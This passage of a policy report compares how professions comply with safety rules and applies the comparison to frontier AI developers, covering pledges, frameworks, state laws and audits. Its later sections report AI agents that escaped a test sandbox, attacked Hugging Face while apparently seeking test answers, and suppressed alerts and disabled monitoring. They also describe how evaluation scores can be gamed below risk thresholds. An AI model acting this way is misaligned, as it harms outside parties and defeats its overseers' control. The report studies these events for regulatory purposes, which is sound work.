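| German banks' loan models | No | No | Partly | Gained | Yes | Partly | Self | Evasion in new lending |
| Banks' trading models | Yes | Yes | Partly | Gained | Yes | Partly | Self | Evasion when capital was short |
| Controlled drug trials after 1962 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Gained | Yes | No | Outside | Internalized by statisticians |
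| Posting of trial results | Yes | No | Partly | Kept | Partly | No | Outside | Evasion, mostly by neglect |
| Nuclear operation after 1979 | Partly | Yes | Yes | Kept | Yes | Yes | Peers | Mostly internalized |
| Anaesthesia monitoring | Partly | Yes | Yes | Kept | Partly | Yes | Peers | Internalized |
| Surgical checklist | No | No | Partly | Lost | No | No | Outside | Symbolic compliance |
| Residents' working hours | Partly | Partly | No | Lost | Yes | No | Outside | Evasion at many hospitals |
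| 737 MAX certification, before the crashes | Partly | No | Yes | Gained | Yes | Partly | Self | Evasion; capture disputed |

In the row on drug trials, the experts are the biostatisticians because many doctors opposed the rule. The table omits some episodes because nobody has measured compliance, as with medical device software, or because the rule is too new, as with the Cyber Resilience Act and the ban on noise in census data. It omits derivatives dealers because Congress exempted most of their contracts, which left no rule to comply with.

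### Same people, different rule

Five of the 13 episodes ended in internalization or something close to it. Comparisons within an episode are more reliable than counting how often each factor appears among those five. If the same people obey one rule and ignore another, their training, character and employer cannot explain the difference.

In the clearest example, scientists at a blood disease laboratory demanded that a colleague confess to a radioactive spill, mocked people who wore lab coats, and cleared their top shelves only before a fire inspection. The three rules had the same legal status, and no outsider regularly punished breaches of any of them. Radioactivity could ruin everyone's experiments, whereas not wearing a coat endangered only the person without one. The scientists' remarks suggest that this difference mattered to them, though people may also call a hazard serious because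 they already follow the rule about it.

Operating theatres offer a similar comparison. American anaesthetists adopted continuous monitoring, which warned them about the accident they feared most. The surgical checklist also involves anaesthetists, yet teams in Copenhagen and Britain skipped much of it. This evidence is weaker because the countries differ, but it suggests that doctors don't consistently follow or resist safety rules.

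The German banks show the effect of letting a party estimate its own risk. When two banks lent to the same company, the bank whose capital requirement depended on its risk estimate gave a lower estimate on average. The reward for a low estimate is the most plausible cause of much of that difference. Safety frameworks written by AI developers also rely heavily on the developer's own estimates.

Drug companies provide the best test of sanctions. The FDA requires them to run controlled trials and post the results. Companies run the trials because the FDA refuses drugs without them, but many have posted results late or not at all, and the FDA has never fined anyone for it. Detection cannot explain the difference, since anyone can look up a missing result. But sanctions may not be the only cause, because a company also wants its trial to succeed and gains little from posting a failure.

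Only one of these comparisons came from a randomised experiment, in which email reminders led more investigators to report their results. An email changes neither the hazard nor the penalty, so inattention must have caused at least some of the missing results. A regulator can fix inattention cheaply, but most of the investigators who were sent reminders still had not reported.

### The cases against each factor

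Whether outsiders can detect violations predicts little on its own. Four rules in the table were easy to check, but the experts internalized only one of them, the duty to run controlled trials. Trial results went unreported even though outsiders could see they were missing, and banks understated their trading risk even though anyone with their daily results could count the days with large losses. Responsible Care's audits also suggest that detection is not enough. But neither of the two rules that were hardest to check produced real compliance, so detection may be necessary even though it is not sufficient.

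Sanctions seem to predict compliance better. Experts internalized three of the four rules for which someone repeatedly imposed a penalty. The exception was the trading rules, which raised a bank's capital requirement after too many bad days. That penalty came later and was apparently too small to outweigh the immediate savings. Scientists internalized the radioactivity log without any outside penalty, but they enforced it on one another. The effect of a sanction seems to depend on whether people have seen it used, because the unused fine for late trial results frightened hardly anyone.

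The power to withhold market access or funding does not by itself predict compliance, because outside bodies also held it in cases that failed. The Federal Aviation Administration could have refused to certify the 737 MAX, the accreditation council could have closed surgical training programmes, and bank supervisors could have rejected a loan model. Each lacked the information, staff or will to do so at the right moment. But people can fear such a power only if someone holds it, and nobody held it over Texas programmers.

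Whether experts already fear the hazard is one of the better predictors of compliance. Experts internalized four of the five rules that most of them thought addressed a real danger. Boeing is a counterexample, because its engineers shared the regulator's goal of preventing crashes but misjudged how pilots would react. At the Davis-Besse nuclear plant, staff misled the NRC even though they knew the danger of a damaged reactor. Biologists were a different kind of exception, because they kept complying after most of them had stopped believing in the hazard. By then they feared losing their grants and provoking Congress.

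In the table, all four rules under which members had a shared fate, meaning that one member's failure would badly hurt the others, led to internalization or nearly so. The chemical companies also had a shared fate after Bhopal, but their programme did not make members cleaner than non-members. The nuclear utilities, by contrast, had a regulator that could close plants, and the anaesthetists had insurers and courts. Shared fate therefore seems to give experts a reason to watch one another, but its effect depends on someone being able to punish those who do not care.

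Changes in experts' authority predict how warmly they receive a rule better than they predict whether they comply. None of the three rules that took authority away from experts worked well. But gaining authority did not make the banks honest about their loans or help Boeing find the fault in its software. In most of the episodes that went well, experts kept about as much authority as they had before.

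Every self-assessed rule in the table failed in some way, and the evidence from German banks suggests why. But self-assessed estimates are not always too low. Before the financial crisis, banks' trading models were, if anything, too cautious. The danger of a low estimate grows when the party making it is short of money or time, which is also when accuracy matters most.

### Too many factors, too few cases

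The table cannot show which of the seven factors caused the outcomes. Each factor has three possible codes, which allows 2,187 combinations, and the table contains 13 of them. Some factors also overlap almost completely. In every episode where fellow experts set the risk estimate, the profession also had a shared fate, so the table cannot separate the effects of these two factors.

The pattern in the hazard column could also be due to luck. If someone marked five of the 13 episodes at random, the chance that at least four of them would be among the five successes, as in the hazard column, would be 41 in 1,287, or about 3%. But with seven independent columns, the chance that at least one would do this well by luck is about 20%. The codes are also not independent of the outcomes, because it is easier to believe that experts feared a hazard after learning that they followed the rule.

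The choice of episodes adds another bias. Scholars study Asilomar, Three Mile Island and the 737 MAX because something dramatic happened, and they rarely write books about professions that quietly follow dull rules. Ordinary compliance is therefore under-represented, even though most academic scientists follow most outside rules. Dramatic episodes also tend to involve a frightened profession, which probably makes shared fate look more important than it is.

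Coding each episode with a single outcome also hides change over time. Few trials in the earliest large audit reported their results on time, but by 2026 most trials past their deadline had posted something. In 2012, that episode would have looked like a much clearer failure than it does now. Nuclear operation would have looked like a complete success until workers found the hole at Davis-Besse in 2002.

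### Which predictors survive?

The most dependable predictor of real compliance is outside checking backed by sanctions that people have seen used. The studies of many plants support this, as does the contrast between the FDA's two rules. The combination matters, because audits without sanctions did little for Responsible Care, and punishment alone had no consistent effect in the review by Simpson and colleagues.

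The next factor is who sets the risk estimate. The German comparison is the best single piece of evidence in any of the episodes, but it covers only one industry, and only two other cases in the table involve self-assessment. A rule's fit with the hazards that experts recognise is about as well supported, by one closely observed laboratory and most of the cases in the table. This fit matters most where no inspector can be present, as in a laboratory at night.

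Past behaviour also predicts compliance, although the table has no column for it. In Short and Toffel's study, facilities with bad records were less likely than others to keep their promises, and a regulator can check a facility's record before deciding how much to trust its promise. Shared fate and jurisdiction are weaker predictors. They help explain why a profession organises itself or welcomes a rule, but neither reliably leads to compliance.

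Formal structures are a poor guide to real compliance. Banks appointed chief risk officers, chemical companies obtained certificates and hospitals recorded near-perfect use of the checklist, with little sign that these steps made the work safer. Such measures are easy to count, which is probably why regulators and companies cite them so often.

How loudly a profession resists at first is also a poor predictor of compliance. The drug company Upjohn went to court over the FDA's demand for controlled trials, which later became routine. Chemists at the university called Eastern refused to use the standard inspection form for about six months, and inspectors then found about as many violations in their laboratories as in the biologists'. James Watson voted against the Asilomar statement, but his field followed the guidelines despite his and others' objections.

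Compliance was often worse when a profession accepted a rule quietly. Chemical companies adopted Responsible Care voluntarily, and some leading surgeons supported the checklist. A profession may object loudly to a rule because it expects the rule to change its work, and accept another calmly because it expects no change.

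## How have AI developers responded to safety rules so far?

The companies that build the most advanced AI models made safety promises before any law required them to. They have kept many of the easier promises and weakened some of the strictest. Several have also lobbied against laws that would make such promises binding. The first legal dispute under those laws concerned how a company interpreted a safety plan it had written.

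### The White House pledges

In 2023 fifteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and Apple joined them in July 2024. These included promises to test their models for dangerous abilities, share information about risks and protect their model weights. Weights are the numbers a model learns during training, and anyone who steals them can run the model without its maker's safeguards. The White House set no penalties and did not arrange for anyone to check whether the companies kept their promises.

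In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) used the wording of the commitments to write 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a programme for detecting insider threats. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and question, using what each company had published about itself up to the end of 2024. They agreed on 363, about 76%, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

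The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off date, scored 13%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where they averaged 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

These figures measure only public disclosure. A "no" means that the researchers found too little published evidence, and only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything. Companies have good reasons not to describe their security, so the 17% probably understates how well they guard their model weights. But secrecy cannot explain every low score, because half the companies scored zero on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, and such rewards only work if outsiders know about them.

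Other scores were too generous. The average for labelling AI-generated images and sound was 92%, partly because companies that made no such products got full marks. The researchers also gave companies credit for progress even if their other actions worked against it. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child abuse material. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which they would probably have done anyway as advertising.

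### Safety frameworks after Seoul

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies each promised to publish a safety framework, which explains how a developer assesses severe risks and what it will do at given thresholds. Four more companies joined later. According to the law firm Freshfields, the original signatories agreed to publish their thresholds before the next summit, in France in early 2025. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that the signatories also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

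Twelve of the 20 signatories had published a framework by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR is a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Its *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six others, including the French company Mistral and all three Chinese signatories, as having published nothing. IBM and Samsung had published documents with a narrower scope. Mistral and Z.ai, the Chinese company formerly called Zhipu AI, still had no framework in July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

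The published frameworks leave companies a lot of freedom. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored all 12 on 65 criteria, many of them adapted from aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best practice on each criterion from its competitors would have scored 54%. Most frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions like pausing development, and they often did not make clear who would make the final decision.

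The scores are low partly because new documents were judged against industries with decades of practice. Some criteria may also matter less than they seem to. For example, a framework earned marks for describing an executive risk officer, but banks that had to appoint one became no safer as a result.

The scores also don't measure whether companies follow what they wrote. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) notes that this is often unclear, and that Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 had promised to let outsiders review their compliance.

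At least one case suggests that frameworks can slow companies down. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that its unreleased model Astra had reached a critical threshold for carrying out cyberattacks by itself. The company paused some internal work on the model until it had stronger security controls (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). Outsiders cannot tell how much work stopped or for how long.

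Companies have also weakened or dropped their strictest promises. Anthropic's first framework committed the company to pause if it could not have adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level of capability. Anthropic replaced that framework on 24 February 2026, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, and the new version dropped the commitment. The company blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, the news site Firstpost reported. The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned similar pledges.

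Anthropic had a serious reason, because a careful company that stops alone may fall behind less careful ones. But the pause was supposed to withstand competition. In 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, provided that the main developers in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped together on terms everyone could verify. Neither offered to go first, so like most of the drivers in Chester Bowles's saying, they were prepared to obey only if others did.

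The Future of Life Institute campaigns for tighter limits on AI, so it is not a neutral judge. But companies' own published documents are enough to show that they weakened their pledges.

### Who fought which law

AI developers have taken different positions on laws, and some have changed their minds. The table covers the three main American bills on the most powerful models and a European code that companies can sign to show they comply with the EU's AI Act.

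| Rule | Main demands | Companies against | Companies in favour | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047 | A safety plan and a way to shut the model down before training begins, yearly outside audits, lawsuits by the state over severe harm | OpenAI, Google, Meta | Anthropic, cautiously, after amendments | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| California's SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety framework, report serious incidents | OpenAI, Meta | Anthropic | In force since January 2026 |
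| New York's RAISE Act | Similar to SB 53, but with 72 hours to report most serious incidents | Technology investors and trade groups | OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the final version | Signed in December 2025, in force from January 2027 |
| EU code for general-purpose AI | Assess and reduce severe risks, report serious incidents, document models | Meta declined to sign | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Mistral signed. xAI signed only the safety chapter | Published in July 2025 |

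SB 1047 was the most demanding of the American bills. OpenAI argued that it would slow innovation and that Congress, not the states, should regulate AI. Other critics feared that the threat of lawsuits would stop companies from releasing open models, which anyone can download and change. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill because it covered only the largest and most expensive models. He thought this might give the public a false sense of security, since smaller models could be dangerous too. The bill never took effect, so these fears were never tested.

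Newsom signed SB 53 a year later. OpenAI had lobbied against it even though it left out the audits and the liability for severe harm. In a letter to the governor, the company asked California to treat developers as compliant if they had already signed the EU code or a testing agreement with the federal government. A company that sells everywhere has a sound reason to dislike differing local laws, as biologists did in 1977. But Congress had passed no law on the most powerful models, so waiting for one would have left those models without binding rules.

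New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act only after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's law. They also cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million.

Both sides have also spent money on elections. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed Leading the Future, a campaign group that opposes strict state rules. It targeted Alex Bores, the legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports AI regulation.

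Lobbying is only one way to influence a law. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how the industry might capture American regulation.

| Channel of influence | Interviews that mentioned it |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting: steering which problems officials work on | 15 of 17 |
| Advocacy, including lobbying | 13 |
| Academic capture: shaping research through funding and jobs | 10 |
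| Information management: controlling what officials learn | 9 |
| Status: officials defer to prestigious companies | 7 |
| Media capture | 7 |

The experts were mostly worried that industry influence would lead to weak rules or none, which Carpenter and Moss would call corrosive capture. But the interviews show only what 17 people believed. The public letters in which companies objected to SB 1047 and SB 53 are better evidence that they tried to influence the law. The letters don't prove capture, because some academics with no obvious stake also opposed SB 1047, and the companies may have been right that parts of it were badly designed.

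Some employees disagreed with their employers. In September 2024 more than 100 current and former staff of leading AI companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, signed a letter urging Newsom to approve SB 1047. In October 2025 Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that had campaigned for SB 53, revealed that OpenAI had subpoenaed his private messages about the bill as part of its lawsuit with Elon Musk. OpenAI replied that it wanted to know whether Musk was secretly backing its critics. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great" and acknowledged that he might be risking his career.

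Prominent researchers disagreed over SB 1047. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, sided with the companies and attacked the bill. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, supported it.

### New York City's hiring law

One of the first binding AI rules in the United States covers employers that use AI. Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that screen job applicants or candidates for promotion with automated tools to have an independent auditor test the tools every year for bias by race or sex. Employers must also post a summary of the results online and tell candidates about the tools.

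For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, which applies only if a hiring tool "substantially" assists or replaces a human decision. Employers judge that for themselves. An employer that posts no audit might not use such a tool, might have decided that its tool does not count, or might be ignoring the law, and someone checking its website cannot tell which.

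An audit that revealed bias would also give evidence to anyone who wanted to sue the employer for discrimination, so some employers had good reason to decide that the law did not cover them.

The New York State Comptroller reported in December 2025 that the New York City department responsible for enforcement had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. State auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases. The department mostly waited for complaints and received only two in two years, which is unsurprising because rejected applicants rarely know that software screened them.

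### The first dispute under SB 53

SB 53 relies on similar self-assessment. It requires developers with at least $500 million in yearly revenue to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. The framework must explain how the company deals with catastrophic risks, those that could kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. Companies may not make misleading statements about their compliance, and fines can reach $1 million per violation. The law made these previously voluntary documents mandatory, but it mostly lets companies decide how strict they should be. A company can also change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons.

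The first public accusation came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the model was the first to reach the "high" level for cybersecurity risk in the company's framework. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, said the framework required safeguards at that level against models that deceive people or sabotage safety research, and accused OpenAI of releasing the model without them.

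OpenAI replied that it needed the safeguards only if a model combined high cyber risk with "long-range autonomy", the ability to work alone for long periods. It called its framework's wording "ambiguous" and had explained its interpretation in the safety report released with the model. OpenAI had concluded from its tests and its experts' judgments that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy, but admitted that it had no definitive way to measure it. Critics answered that the wording was clear and that OpenAI should have corrected any ambiguity before the release (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

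OpenAI may have been sincere. A framework written before such a model existed is likely to be unclear in places, and a safeguard against autonomous misbehaviour makes less sense for a model that can't act alone for long. However, OpenAI wrote the rule, interpreted it and estimated the risk, and each judgement allowed it to release the model sooner. The German banks that set their own risk estimates were in a similar position.

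California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, enforces the law. His office would not confirm or deny investigating the release, and no official finding on the complaint appears to be public. Stelling and colleagues had already warned that it was legally unclear what counts as a company violating its own framework.

### California sues OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing experimental models' hacking skills in a supposedly isolated environment. About 700 AI agents broke out and attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and data. The agents reached five customer datasets, and Hugging Face concluded that they were looking for the answers to the test. OpenAI said it did not know it had lost control until Hugging Face told it days later.

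OpenAI responded partly by asking for more regulation. In August it proposed that California require developers to monitor models during training and testing, and to meet stronger cybersecurity standards. Two years earlier it had opposed SB 1047, which would also have imposed duties on developers before they began training a model.

Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Fortune that such rules could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors that cannot afford them. OpenAI had made much the same argument against state rules in its letter to Newsom a year earlier. The objection has limited force while the law covers only companies with $500 million in revenue, but it would matter more if legislators extended the requirements to smaller ones. Kimura also accepted that the safeguards might be necessary.

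Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* bases the case on two general laws, one against unfair business practices and one against public nuisances. The state alleges that OpenAI:

- knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment, with their usual safeguards removed;
- missed or ignored signs, in the weeks before the attack, that agents had already escaped;
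- misled the public about its monitoring and broke its own internal policies;
- obstructed the investigation by refusing to give details of all the incidents it knew about.

One reason for relying on general laws may be that SB 53 defines serious incidents narrowly. Most of its categories require a death, an injury or a catastrophe, and nobody is known to have been hurt in the Hugging Face attack. Another category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI could therefore argue that SB 53 did not require it to report the attack.

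*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the lawsuit singled the company out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published since July. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

The dispute over those reports matters for other developers too. OpenAI had told investigators about more than 80 occasions on which it lost control of agents during testing, but had published only 27, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The unpublished cases may have been minor, and OpenAI had no obvious legal duty to publish most of them, but the difference shows that readers of voluntary reports cannot know what a company has left out.

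The lawsuit could also discourage openness. Part of the state's case rests on OpenAI's own disclosures, such as its October report that agents used inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. A competitor that published nothing would have given the state less evidence. Nuclear operators keep INPO's inspection reports secret for a similar reason.

The state is seeking fines of up to $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the fines would total at most $400,000, less than a thousandth of the revenue that brings a company under SB 53. A court could count many more violations, for instance one for each misled customer. The state also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged violations and change how it tests models, which could cost it far more.

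### Outside reviewers

Anthropic now publishes reports on the risks of its models, and it let METR review part of one. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July 2026, the risk of its models causing a catastrophe by pursuing unintended aims was low. In a review published in October, METR's best guess was that this was correct, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". METR also doubted that Anthropic's methods would have revealed a higher risk if there had been one.

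After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public report, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. The review is good evidence that outside access can reveal problems that disclosure does not. Anthropic deserves credit for allowing a critical review, but METR had no power to make the company change anything.

More companies will soon have outside reviewers. In September 2026 leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, another set of voluntary commitments. On 3 December the White House announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire external auditors by 31 December. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that the minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are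 not due until the end of January 2027, so the companies will choose their auditors before it is settled what the auditors should check. The chemical industry's audits had little effect partly because they examined management systems rather than emissions, so the content of these standards will matter a good deal.

### What AI researchers think

The companies' positions are an unreliable guide to what their researchers want. In *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021) surveyed 524 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences. Strong majorities wanted safety research to have more priority and research to be reviewed for possible harms before publication. Respondents trusted scientific and international organisations more than most technology companies to shape AI in the public interest.

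Later surveys had similar results. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace and colleagues reported that about 70% of 2,778 researchers wanted society to give AI safety research more priority. The Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that 56% of about 1,000 American experts worried more that the government would regulate AI too little than too much, as did 58% of the general public.

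Staff at the leading companies are a small part of these samples and may think differently. Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) surveyed 51 experts for *Towards Best Practices in AGI Safety and Governance*. Almost all agreed that leading laboratories should test models for dangerous abilities before release and let outsiders audit them. Respondents from such laboratories agreed with the proposed practices slightly more, on average, than those from universities and campaign groups. But the researchers chose whom to invite, and people who care about safety were probably more likely to reply.

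Public statements by staff show a division between employees and executives. An open letter of October 2025 called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it. The Future of Life Institute counted six current employees of Anthropic, five of Google DeepMind and four of OpenAI among the signatories, but no one from those companies' leadership. The chief executive of Z.ai did sign, although his company had not published the framework it promised at Seoul. The employees who signed are a tiny share of the thousands who work at their companies. Some of the others may agree with the letter but fear for their careers, while others presumably think a ban would be a mistake.

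As with the licensing of software engineers, support for regulation in general is weak evidence of how researchers would react to a rule that interrupted their own work. There seems to be no published survey of whether staff at the leading AI companies follow the safety rules that already apply to them.

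## What should be expected when AI developers face binding mandates?

On 1 January 2027 New York and Illinois will join California in regulating the companies that build the most advanced AI models. Judging by the earlier episodes, developers will quickly take the steps that outsiders can see, such as publishing documents and hiring auditors. Where only the developer can measure a risk, its measurements will tend to favor the developer. These forecasts are educated guesses from a small, hand-picked set of cases, and regulators could still change most of the conditions behind them.

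### Promises that are easy to keep

Like California's law, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* makes large developers publish a safety framework and follow it, but lets them define their own thresholds for catastrophic risk. A developer that breaks its framework can be fined up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that. For the smallest companies the law covers, $1 million is less than 18 hours of revenue.

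The closest precedent is Responsible Care, whose members set their own pollution targets. Every covered developer will probably publish a framework, because anyone can notice a missing one. But the frameworks will probably become vaguer, because a fine for breaking promises gives a company's lawyers a reason to remove promises the company might break. A developer that has promised to pause when a model reaches a certain score risks a fine if it carries on, while one that has promised only to "consider" pausing risks very little.

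The forecast here is that most frameworks will not be stricter by 2029. That would change if the state set minimum contents, as the FDA did when it described what a well-controlled drug trial had to include. Developers must publish any material change to a framework, with a justification, within 30 days, so anyone can check the forecast by counting the firm commitments in each version.

### Scores just below the threshold

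The German banks are the best guide to what happens when developers assess themselves against a threshold. If crossing the threshold obliges a developer to add costly safeguards or delay a release, the results it reports will tend to fall just below the threshold, even if nobody lies.

Suppose a company must add safeguards once a model can solve 50% of a set of hacking tasks, and the model's true rate is 52%. If each test has a standard error of 4 percentage points, the model will score below 50% on a single test about 31% of the time. The testers also choose how many attempts the model gets, which tools it may use and how long it may work. If they try four equally defensible set-ups with independent errors and report the lowest score, that score will be below 50% about 77% of the time. The RAISE Act exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, so the company might well have broken no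 rule.

This would be much riskier for the company if outsiders could re-run the test with their own set-up. A gap between the company's score and an outside tester's for the same model would be a sign of it. A cluster of published scores just under the thresholds would also be suspicious, but so few companies release such models that it could easily be chance.

Some evidence suggests that companies do not always underestimate their own risks. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that its model Astra had reached a critical threshold, and banks' trading models overestimated risk before the financial crisis. Companies are most likely to underestimate risk when they are short of time or money, for instance when a competitor has just released a better model.

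### Incidents nobody else has seen

New York will require developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. The state defines these incidents as narrowly as California does, so a company can often decide that an alarming event doesn't qualify.

In medical training, a close parallel, interns told independent researchers about far more violations of the limits on hours than the body that could close their programmes had found. AI companies will probably report incidents that are already public or plainly covered by the rules, and leave most others unreported by classifying them as minor, often lawfully.

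New York's confidentiality rules may encourage compliance. The state's freedom of information law will not apply to the reports, so newspapers can't use it to obtain them. This lowers *C*, the cost of complying in the earlier inequality. But as with INPO's secret inspection reports, confidentiality also stops outsiders from checking what the companies left out.

Employees could change the outcome because they often know about incidents that a regulator does not. Illinois's law creates confidential reporting channels and protects staff who raise safety concerns, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). From 1 January 2028, New York must produce a yearly report with anonymised incident totals. If it shows many incidents that the public had never heard of, companies will have been more open than this forecast expects. A total near zero would be harder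 to interpret, since it could mean that models are safe, that the definition of an incident is narrow, or that companies are not reporting incidents.

### Auditors and safety teams

Illinois will be the first state to require independent yearly audits, starting on 1 January 2028. Under a May draft of the law, the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), the developer would hire and pay the auditor, but neither could have a financial interest in the other, and the fee could not depend on the findings. The auditor could see unredacted documents and would report whether the developer had "substantially complied" with the law, which includes following its own framework. The developer would then have to publish a redacted copy of the report.

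These audits would go further than Responsible Care's, which checked only for a management system. Illinois's attorney general can also seek fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026). But the auditor measures the company against a framework the company wrote. The most likely result is better record-keeping, mostly favourable reports with a few small exceptions, and little effect on which models companies release.

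Changing who hires the auditors might matter more than adding requirements. In a randomised trial published in 2013, Esther Duflo and three other economists studied factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, which normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. These auditors tended to report readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For one group of factories, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and checked some of their readings. Those auditors reported more honestly, and the factories then polluted less. In Illinois, a useful sign will be whether a developer rehires an auditor who reports a serious breach.

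The outside auditors and internal safety teams promised under the White House accord are due sooner, by the end of 2026. The pledges are voluntary, and no deadline applies to the auditors' work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The teams will almost certainly exist on time. Banks also appointed chief risk officers promptly, with little sign that this made the banks safer. A safety team is more likely to change decisions if it can delay a release and its head can't be fired for doing so. The clearest evidence of a team's influence would be a company postponing a profitable model because its own team objected.

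### How AI companies differ from earlier professions

Some differences make real compliance more likely. Only a handful of companies meet the revenue test, so a small office could get to know all of them, whereas Texas had too many programmers for any official to know. Employees and students uncovered several breaches of the recombinant DNA rules, and AI companies employ many people who worry about safety and might do the same.

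As with the nuclear utilities, one AI company's mistake may also lead to rules for all of them. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that the federal AI task force took its first action after a model that Anthropic was testing submitted visa applications. A company that expects to be regulated because of a competitor's mistake has a reason to want that competitor inspected.

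Some developers have asked for regulation. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes OpenAI's June 2026 proposal for a federal law that would adopt the main requirements of the California, New York and Illinois laws and override state law. This is only modest evidence of goodwill, since a single national rule would also be cheaper to follow. Harvard wanted federal DNA standards for much the same reason.

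Fast development makes compliance less likely. A company that releases a model every three months may release four between yearly audits. NIH took two and a half years to loosen its first DNA rules, and an AI rule that took as long to revise might specify tests that are no longer informative.

Regulators also have far less expertise than the companies. Governor Hochul announced the first full-time hire at New York's AI oversight office in September 2026 (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). The state's attorney general set up a separate enforcement unit in November (EconoTimes, 2026, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*). Developers will pay the oversight office's costs, so its main difficulty may be finding people who understand the models and don't already work for the companies. States could also pool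 what they learn. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, suggests sharing confidential reports through an existing platform for financial regulators.

The federal government has more expertise, but its independence is in doubt. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), staff at the Commerce Department's AI standards centre have been reporting informally to the White House. Governments also compete to host AI companies, which gives them a reason to regulate them lightly. American legislators similarly feared losing business to London when they exempted derivatives.

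The least familiar difference is that AI models now do much of the work. Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that its model Claude had written more than 90% of the company's code contributions the previous month. In the blood disease laboratory, safety habits survived because scientists taught newcomers and scolded colleagues, but nobody can embarrass a coding agent into following safety rules. A company can give every agent the same instructions and record everything it does, which Walter could not do with his students. But agents inside OpenAI had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, so the records also need protection from the agents.

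### Do the comparisons mislead?

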